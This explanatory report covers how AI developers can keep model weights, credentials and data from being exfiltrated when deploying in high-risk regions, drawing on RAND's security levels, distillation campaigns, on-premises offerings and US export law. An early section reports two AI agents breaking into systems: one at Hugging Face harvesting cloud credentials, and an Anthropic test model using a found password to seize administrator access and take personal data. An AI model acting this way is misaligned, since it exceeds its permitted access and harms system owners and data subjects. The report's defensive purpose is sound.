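# Limiting what model weights, credentials and data leave secured environments when AI systems are deployed in high-risk regions

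## What can leave, who might take it, and what makes a region risky

AI developers often run their systems outside their home countries. They sell access to foreign customers, rent space in foreign data centres, ship servers and send employees abroad. A high-risk region is a place where legal compulsion, espionage, untrusted partners, diversion of equipment or armed conflict makes loss more likely than at the developer's home sites. Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of something out of the place where it is meant to stay. Developers worry especially about the exfiltration of model weights, credentials and data. These differ so much in size, and in what a thief can do with them, that a control that protects one may do almost nothing to protect another.

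### The three assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The most powerful models now cost billions of dollars to build, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), so stealing one saves a thief even more.

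The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for people who download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Someone with stolen weights is in the same position. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public, but a company that runs an open-weight model in a risky region still has credentials and data to protect.

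Size is the defender's main advantage in protecting model weights. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) notes that a thief has to extract far more data to steal a model than to steal individual customers' records, and that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

A credential is a password, token, certificate or hardware key that proves identity to a system. Encryption keys are technically different but pose the same problem, because both are tiny and valuable for what they open. A terabyte of weights is about 31 billion times larger than a typical 32-byte key. A traffic limit that would delay the weights for weeks would let the key through at once, and an employee could also photograph the key.

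The breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how one stolen credential can lead to others. In July 2026 an attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. Over one weekend, the intruder collected cloud credentials and moved into other internal clusters, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. The intruder was an AI agent, software that carries out long tasks by itself, and CBS News later attributed the break-in to OpenAI's agents. Anthropic has disclosed a similar case from a security test. An early version of one of its models found a saved password, used it to become an administrator of an outside company's system, and then obtained more credentials and one person's personal data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic зупинила навчання ШІ-моделі більш ніж на місяць*.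 The owner of stolen credentials can cancel them, but has no way to cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights.

Data are the most scattered of the three. Training sets, customer records, prompts and logs end up in databases, backups, laptops and suppliers' systems, often under several countries' laws. They also travel in ways their owners don't expect. Anthropic found in 2026 that two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, had been quietly passing some of their own users' requests to its model Claude and keeping the answers for training. Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reported that the requests contained internal company code, corporate documents, names, contact details and working credentials. One batch held login details for a Russian government agency's database. A developer that treats customer data and credentials as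 separate problems will therefore probably miss the credentials in the data.

### Keys, erasure and the secured environment

Encryption uses a key, a short string of random digits, to make a file unreadable. The same key, or a partner to it, restores the file. A defender can therefore protect terabytes of data by guarding a few bytes. This works well against someone who pulls a disk out of a server that is switched off, but much less well while the model is running. Ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights in memory to use them, and anyone who fully controls the machine can read them there.

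Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. Deleting a key takes moments, while overwriting terabytes of data takes hours and requires access to the machines. If the developer keeps the key outside the region, it can erase the data without anyone needing access to the machines there. The method fails if a forgotten backup of the key survives or if a thief has already made a decrypted copy of the data.

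Encryption also fails if someone later breaks it. Foreign intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it one day, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption, ProtoThema reported, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. An encrypted disk left behind in a region is exposed in the same way as an intercepted message. This may matter less for weights, since newer models quickly overtake old ones, but exposing medical records or the names of a government's informants can be dangerous even decades later.

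A secured environment is the machines, networks and rooms where the developer enforces its access rules. It may cover only part of a building, such as the developer's locked cage in a rented data centre but not the loading dock. The host is a party other than the developer that owns or runs the building and the machines. Where there is a host, the developer can enforce some of its rules only with the host's cooperation or with hardware that the host cannot open.

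### Five forms of exposure

RAND groups the places where weights need protection according to the model's use there, such as training, research or serving the public. A company planning to enter a region will find it more useful to ask what will physically be there and who will hold it. There are five common arrangements.

The lightest form of deployment is remote service, in which the weights stay outside the region and people inside it send requests over the internet. Customers' login credentials, their data and the model's answers are then in the region.

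Competitors can use a model's answers to train a new model that imitates it, a process called distillation, without obtaining the original weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies that had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Part of the traffic ran through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide where a request comes from, so a developer that refuses to serve a country may be serving it anyway. According to Xakep, Anthropic counted more than 151 million requests from Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, at times from more than 3,500 fake accounts. The legal and policy journal Just Security points out that it is hard to measure from outside how much capability the copier gains.

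The second arrangement is a regional data centre that the developer or a cloud partner runs. It puts a full copy of the weights in the region, along with administrators' credentials and customer logs. If a cloud partner runs the site, the partner is the host.

When a model is installed on a customer's premises, the customer becomes the host. RAND describes on-premises deployment as a separate organisation running the model independently. A bank or ministry may want this so that its data never reach the developer, but the developer can then no longer see for itself who handles the machines.

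Shipped equipment is a fourth form. Servers, drives and network devices pass through customs, warehouses and repair shops, sometimes with weights, keys or stored passwords still on them. Somebody can alter a device on its way in or read its contents on its way out.

Finally, people who travel to the region or live there carry laptops, phones and hardware keys, as well as knowledge. A model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND puts it. The same study mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A careful developer doesn't let employees carry weights on laptops, but a laptop may hold a credential that gives access to weights on another continent. A business trip can therefore expose a data centre at home.

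### Where the regional risk comes from

Compelled access is the use of legal orders or other pressure to make a host, a local subsidiary or an employee hand over data, credentials or weights. Data are the most exposed, because a security service can use customer records and logs immediately, and the people running the AI service can usually read them. Credentials come next, since an official can order an employee to unlock a device. Weights are at risk where officials can obtain both a copy and its decryption key.

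Espionage threatens all three assets, and credentials usually provide access to the weights and data. A government can also recruit insiders. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the methods, and the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Insiders already have valid credentials, so controls that only block outsiders do not stop them. Locally employed staff may be under particular pressure because they and their families live under the government that wants their help.

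Diversion happens when a buyer or middleman passes equipment or access on to a third country that the developer would not have supplied. Anything still stored on the equipment goes with it. Reselling accounts through proxies diverts access without shipping equipment, and it also endangers data because a proxy's operator can save what passes through. According to Anthropic, as reported by Xakep, the Chinese company SenseTime bought stored conversations between users and Claude from outside suppliers.

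War differs from the other risks because it leads to more destruction than theft. The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf put whole sites at risk. Secrets are exposed when staff flee before destroying keys and cancelling credentials, or when an army occupies a site with the machines intact. RAND lists both "armed break-in" and "military takeover" as ways to steal weights.

Which regions are risky depends on whose model it is. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls in autumn 2026 that could restrict the overseas deployment of language models deemed "world-leading". A Chinese developer could therefore face a similar problem in places that an American developer considers safe.

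### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most of the vocabulary for discussing these threats comes from the 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The categories are running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the security system, AI-specific attacks such as distillation, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for instance), physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

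The study then defines five classes of attacker by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and a matching security level for each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a management system |
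| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make copying weights difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing (memory that stays encrypted during use), four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

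The defence a regional data centre needs against software flaws depends heavily on the attacker's class. An OC2 attacker, a competent professional looking for easy targets, will mostly rely on flaws that are already public. Prompt updates defeat this attacker, but old flaws still work too often. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware were still exploiting flaws from 2010–2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a software flaw that the software's vendor had fixed more than two years earlier.

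An OC5 attacker, a leading state with a high-priority target, may have a stock of zero-days to use against the same server. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no update exists to fix them. They are expensive, but that offers less protection than it seems to, because a state that has already paid to find them can use them again in many operations. The remaining defences are to run less software on the machines that matter and to put several independent barriers behind one another, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough. RAND asks developers to assume that attackers may have zero-days from SL3 upwards, though its experts disagreed about how feasible "direct access to zero-days at scale" is.

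The framework has two limits in high-risk regions. First, most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government stealing in secret, whereas a data centre may also face the government of the country it is in. RAND warns that organisations will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Second, the attacker classes date from 2024. If an AI agent can run a break-in like the one at Hugging Face from start to finish, groups with modest skills may soon be capable of attacks that the framework expects only from a higher class.

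Experts also disagree about the top of the scale. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, but the later SL5 Standard sets traffic limits for that level.

As of December 2026, the leading American developers were well short of it. The Financial Times reported on 4 December, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, as Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.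 It has also postponed training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, UA.News reported, based on the company's share-listing documents. A developer that cannot reliably keep a determined state out of its own sites should not expect to do so at a site run by someone else.

### The record of known thefts

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to be on the public record as of 5 December 2026.

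RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Two cases are not many, but both suggest that giving copies to outsiders, as an on-premises installation does, deserves at least as much attention as hacking.

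The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the victim. According to RAND, most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that a state has stolen a certain model, and that one in five such thefts would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the estimate only to about 8%. If four in five would have become public, it should lower the estimate to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is closer to that of criminals, who demand ransoms, or leakers, who post files online. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly reassuring about criminals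 and leakers, but it is weak evidence that intelligence services have not stolen a model.

In October 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack, a workplace chat system, through flaws in third-party products, according to thezvi's *AI #192*. Access to Slack is some way short of access to the weights, but workplace chats often contain passwords. The record of incidents may also stay thin for institutional reasons. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance, and trusted systems for sharing incident reports came second.

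## Choosing what to place in the region

The strongest control is to keep an asset out of the region. Nobody there can steal, seize or demand a file that the developer keeps at home. The developer has to decide early, because once it has sent weights abroad, it can't be sure of getting every copy back. But keeping assets at home loses the developer some business, because some customers cannot lawfully send their data to another country and others don't want their work to depend on a foreign company.

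### What each arrangement puts at risk

Who operates the machines matters as much as where they are.

| Arrangement | Who can touch the weights | Credentials in the region | Data that build up there | What the developer can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service from abroad | Nobody in the region | Customers' logins | Whatever customers save themselves | All access, at once |
| Regional site run by the developer | The developer's administrators, and the landlord if the building is rented | Administrators' accounts, machine certificates, decryption keys | Prompts, answers, logs, backups | Access and the weights, while it still controls the machines |
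| Regional site run by a cloud partner | The partner's operators, unless the hardware shuts them out | The same, mostly in the partner's hands | The same, in the partner's systems | The model, with the partner's cooperation |
| Customer's building, run by a supplier | The supplier's operators, and anyone the customer lets near the machines | The supplier's and the customer's accounts | Everything stays with the customer | Updates, and the model while the connection lasts |
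| Disconnected copy handed to the customer | The customer, limited only by the hardware | Everything needed to start and run the model | Everything, out of the developer's sight | New versions and support |

When a developer serves the region from abroad, most of the data accumulates on the developer's systems. Some developers limit how much they keep. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company will not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. This leaves less data to steal from the developer, but it doesn't affect the copies that the customer keeps. Serving the region from abroad also leaves the developer exposed to distillation.

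The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues on security grounds for cloud services run by American companies. The operator can check who its customers are, record how they use the computing power, and revoke their access. A company that sells chips outright can no longer monitor or control them once they leave the country. IFP was writing about chips, but its argument applies more strongly to model weights, because a buyer can divert a chip only once but can copy a file any number of times. IFP also counts American-run data centres inside the customer's country as cloud services, though revocation is less certain there because it works only while the operator controls the building.

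The same model can also have different operators on the same cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs the software that answers requests when customers use Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs that software and AWS handles logins and billing. Anthropic lists itself as the processor of customers' data on its own platform, and AWS as the processor on Bedrock. To find out who holds the logs in a region, a developer needs to know the exact product as well as the cloud partner.

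### A government customer 6,000 km away

Customers often ask for a local model because they expect a distant one to be slow. Suppose a ministry wants help drafting letters, and the developer's nearest data centre is 6,000 km away by cable. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes 30 milliseconds each way, or 60 milliseconds for the round trip. Network equipment adds slightly to this delay. Opening an encrypted connection takes about two more round trips, but only once.

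Delay alone rarely justifies putting weights in a high-risk region. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and the distance adds 60 milliseconds, or 0.6%. Because the words arrive in a stream, the ministry's staff notice only a slightly later start. An AI agent that makes 200 requests in sequence would take 12 seconds longer on a job that might last an hour. Live conversation is more sensitive to delay, but a site in a safer country 1,000 km away would cut the round trip to 10 milliseconds.

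Outages are a better reason to place a model in the region. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and a cut undersea cable can take much longer to repair. An emergency call centre can't wait for the connection to return the way letters can. A second cable route helps, and so does keeping a small open-weight model on local machines for emergencies, which puts no secret weights at risk.

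Data law may also rule out service from abroad, because some laws require the data to stay in the country however good the connection is (covered in the later section on data). The ministry may also fear that the developer's own government will one day order the service to stop, which a better connection would not prevent.

### The case against depending on a foreign supplier

At the G7 summit in June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The US government had just made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its newest models, as the National Law Review reported in July. A ministry that had built its casework around one of those models would have had to stop work or find a replacement within days.

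IFP counts the power to revoke access as a security advantage, but customers fear that power. IFP acknowledges that most countries want American technology without American dependency, and that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing. For customers with such concerns, it recommends confidential computing and data centres in their own countries. Yet it also praises cloud services for their "stickiness", meaning that recurring subscriptions tie customers to American infrastructure for the long term, which a foreign government could reasonably take as a warning.

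Downloadable Chinese models at least avoid the risk of an American cutoff, because no supplier can withdraw a file that the customer already has. They are also cheap, and the loss in quality is modest. American government evaluators judged one of them, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. According to the National Law Review, by mid-2026 these models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models.

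However, a country that downloads a model still depends on whoever develops the next version. About nine-tenths of the computing capacity for developing frontier models is under American or Chinese control, according to the National Law Review. Several "sovereign" models are built on foreign ones. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, for instance, builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using Chinese models can also create legal problems for a company with American export obligations.

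The objection is strongest where a service must not stop. A ministry that cares mainly about confidentiality has less reason to demand its own copy of the weights, since it can keep its documents private in other ways. A developer that refuses to hand over its weights protects them, but because free alternatives exist, the customer may well run a competitor's model instead.

### Frontier models for customers' own buildings

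On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. The customer supplies space, power and cooling, and AWS installs and runs the equipment. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way, and installation normally takes three to six months once the site is ready.

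Two of the first interested customers gave reasons that have little to do with speed. Akbank, a Turkish bank, cited rules that keep banks' systems and data inside Turkey. Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology company, cited lawyers' duty of confidentiality. A third, Brazil's state oil company Petrobras, said only that it was exploring the idea, as Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reported.

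Prompts and answers stay in the customer's building, and automated safety checks run there too. Management and software updates pass through an AWS region outside it, according to HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), which relays a diagram from Anthropic. That connection should let the suppliers replace or withdraw a model, but it also means the customer still depends on them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, concludes that the offer is much better for customers worried about the supplier seeing their data, but doesn't help those worried about whether they could carry on without the supplier. He adds that AWS and Anthropic, as American companies, remain subject to American law.

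The public claims about security mostly concern the customer's data. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that its Nitro v7 hardware gives "zero operator access", meaning that not even AWS staff can see what the chips are processing. Cornelißen found no independent test of this claim and no statement about who owns the weights. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos*, AWS also says that the product meets Anthropic's security requirements, and Infobae names Nitro v7 as one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. These are encouraging signs, but running the model on site requires a copy of the weights there, and the customer controls physical access to the site. Hardware that keeps AWS employees from seeing a bank's prompts doesn't necessarily keep the bank, or police who enter the bank, from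 getting Anthropic's weights.

Google goes further towards full separation. Its Gemini models run on Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in a connected form and an air-gapped form. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes hardware that Google manages and connects to the customer's local network. The air-gapped form has no connection to outside networks. Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president responsible for the product, says that it runs on equipment Google supplies. In July 2026 Google offered Indian businesses and public bodies Gemini inside their own infrastructure, with supporting services that need no public internet connection, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). Fraga (2026) notes in *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados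 e altamente seguros* that Google announced a version for European sovereign clouds in November.

Google and the chip maker Nvidia rely on confidential computing to protect these installations. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) says this hides prompts and training data even from whoever operates the machines. Nvidia adds that model owners can guard against unauthorized access and tampering, which comes closer to promising protection for model weights.

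The hardest case may be an appliance from the American company Cirrascale, which runs Gemini on a single air-gapped server owned by Cirrascale or the customer. "It is completely outside of Google," the company's Dave Driggers said in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*. Confidential computing protects the weights, and the model disappears from the server when the power is cut. These protections should help against a thief who takes the server, but they are less help against an owner who keeps it running and has months to work on it out of Google's sight.

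OpenAI took a different approach when it supplied its o3 model to an American national laboratory. According to Replicated's *openai and the future of self hosted software*, engineers carried the weights by hand into a facility that bans phones and other electronics, and installed them on the laboratory's supercomputer. OpenAI relied heavily on the customer to protect the model, but that customer was part of its own government. Few customers in a high-risk region could match the laboratory's strict physical security and also have as little reason to leak the model.

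A customer that insists on owning its model can start from an open one. The software company Palantir sells American agencies a system that runs Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated machines, and the agencies own the models they train with it, including the weights (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). The original weights are already public, so the remaining concern is protecting the agency's own version, which may have absorbed sensitive data.

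### Are weights safer than their host?

Anyone who runs a model for a developer could in principle copy it. A public dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to tell whether a developer has dealt with this risk. Habryka argued on the web forum LessWrong that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and he applied this argument to Anthropic.

Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, whose commitments grow stricter as its models grow more capable. Under the policy's ASL-3 standard, the company promised strong protection against several kinds of attackers who might steal model weights, including corporate espionage teams. The standard excluded "sophisticated insiders" and states that target the company specifically. Habryka noted that customers could use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would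 host the model too. He inferred that many ordinary data centres held copies of the weights. A senior executive at one of these hosts could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. If so, Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect the weights against corporate espionage.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. Habryka asked whether that held even if a host's executives approved the theft. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that an update in May had already excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also called the scenario out of scope and doubted that executives would approve it.

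Much of the argument was then about the word "insider". The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought readers would take insiders to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that extending the term to Google's management would remove much of the promise's content. Karnofsky took the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He said he did not know why the policy defined it differently, and he promised to push for clearer wording.

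The technical question matters more for other developers. One commenter argued that a well-built cloud keeps its own employees out even when they are standing next to the server. He wrote that AWS's Nitro design has no master account for staff, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He also cited a paper by Anthropic on the protections that data centres would need, most of which were not yet standard practice.

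Habryka's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, at least for the hardware of 2025. A review can show that a single technician has no way in, but it is much harder to show this for a company that owns the building, designs the hardware and writes its software. Still, he did not think a theft was likely. He estimated a chance of about 6% that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

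Habryka's critics said that an American company caught stealing weights would face criminal charges and lasting damage to its business. This reassurance mostly doesn't apply in a high-risk region, where a host acting on its own government's orders need not fear the local courts and may be in more danger if it refuses. Karnofsky's answer also depended on how capable the models were. He worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and allowed that theft by a host could become a larger risk with more capable AI. Developers should therefore assume that a host can reach the weights unless the hardware prevents it.

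Apple uses such hardware in Google's data centres. Its devices send requests only to software that Apple has approved, and it keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines involved, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). The most sensitive checks rely on security components from at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or careless vendor can't defeat them. Apple built this to protect its users' data, but developers can similarly protect weights with attestation, a signed statement from a chip proving which hardware and software are running.

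### Sending only part of what the developer has

A developer that places something in the region can still limit what a thief would gain, for example by sending a smaller or older model. Anthropic's strongest model line, Fable, is available for on-premises use only in some places, while Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are offered more widely. Google's promise to process Indian customers' requests in India covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from its faster and cheaper line.

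Open-weight models give a rough guide to how old a model must be for its theft to matter little. If the best of them are six to eight months behind the frontier, a thief who steals a frontier model from a year ago gains little general ability beyond what a free download provides. The theft could still reveal the developer's methods, or skills that the open models lack. Customers also have little reason to pay for a model that is no better than a free one. A smaller model is usually worth less, but it is also quicker to steal, since a model one-tenth as large takes one-tenth of the time to send over the same connection.

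Some customers could use a modest local model for secret documents and a stronger one abroad for everything else. This fails when employees paste secret documents into the stronger model to get better answers. The local model therefore has to be good enough for the work that must stay in the region.

Training checkpoints and research code should almost never be placed in the region. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, some before the developer added its safeguards. Research code can show a competitor how to build the next model as well as the current one. A site that only answers questions needs neither, so leaving them out doesn't affect the customer. Developers may be tempted to include them when they have idle chips in the region and want to use them for training.

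The developer can also allow inference (running the finished model) but forbid fine-tuning (training it further on the customer's examples). Fine-tuning brings training data into the region and creates new weight files that somebody has to store, back up and move. A site that only runs inference has little reason to send out a very large file, so an alarm on such transfers will produce few false alerts. Without fine-tuning, the model's output is somewhat worse for customers with unusual languages or specialist vocabulary, though they can often make up part of the difference by including reference documents in their prompts. The ban doesn't stop a thief with a usable copy from training it elsewhere on any data.

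## What the law requires when models and chips cross borders

A developer must also check whether it may lawfully send what it plans to deploy to a region. American export law matters most, because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology. It strictly controls chips but leaves weights largely unregulated. The United States adopted a rule on weights in January 2025, never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026. The European Union requires developers to protect their most powerful models from theft but lets them decide many of the details. The later section on data covers the separate laws that apply to data, such as the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), and Saudi proposals for "data embassies".

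### Exports, re-exports and releases

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, so sending a file abroad is an export, just as shipping a server is. A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country.

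A company can also export technology without sending anything abroad. As the legal website Lawfare explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. "Release" normally means letting someone inspect the technology or explaining it to them, for example by showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California.

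The regulations still apply after an item leaves the country. Suppose a supplier ships servers from Texas to Singapore, the buyer sends them on to Malaysia, and a data centre there later puts them to a prohibited use. The supplier's shipment is an export, the buyer's is a re-export, and the data centre's change of use is an in-country transfer. Each may need a licence. American law can also cover goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

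This reach lets American officials set security conditions for buildings they don't control. The Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse an exporter a licence, so it can also make the licence depend on what the buyer does. In January 2026, for example, the bureau agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China if the exporter could show, among other things, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also covers unauthorized remote access to the chips.

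Exporters have good reason to take such conditions seriously. The American company Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to China, which was twice the value of the goods and the maximum the law allows. But the exporter is fined only after the equipment is gone, and the fine doesn't penalize the party that ended up with it.

A company can generally send or store unclassified technology abroad without it counting as an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it throughout, and if the company doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Giving someone the key may itself count as an export. This exclusion could help with an encrypted backup, but a model that runs in the region has to be decrypted there.

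### The control on weights that nobody enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the American export control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

The rule set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations during training. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A closed model could therefore become exempt without any change to it if a competitor released a more powerful open-weight model.

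For models above the threshold, the rule required a licence for every destination. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that it also had its own foreign direct product rule, a type of provision that covers goods made abroad with American technology. The main exception was for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. They could export weights anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries, but they could store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security conditions.

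An American developer could therefore probably have run its best model in Brazil without an individual licence, as long as it secured the site to the government's standard. Owners of foreign data centres could apply for advance approval to receive chips, but that approval came with requirements on access and security, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes.

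Companies never had to meet these requirements. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave them until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would repeal the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told his staff not to enforce it.

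The formal repeal took another 18 months. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Until the repeal, the weight control remained in the regulations, so a developer that read only the text could have thought it applied.

A new rule on chips finally repealed the control on model weights on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the changes to the regulations, which include the removal of both entry 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) also conclude that the controls on weights are gone. Some headlines described the new rule as a second AI Diffusion Rule, but it does not keep the weight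 control in another form.

Embargoes and lists of prohibited buyers still apply, and the government can still impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter. But no general American export rule now specifies how a developer must secure a frontier model it stores abroad. A developer can adopt the same protections voluntarily, but it bears the cost while less careful competitors don't.

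### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how much it could do with a single letter. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government didn't publish the order, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no details of the security concern. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it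 the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that he relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

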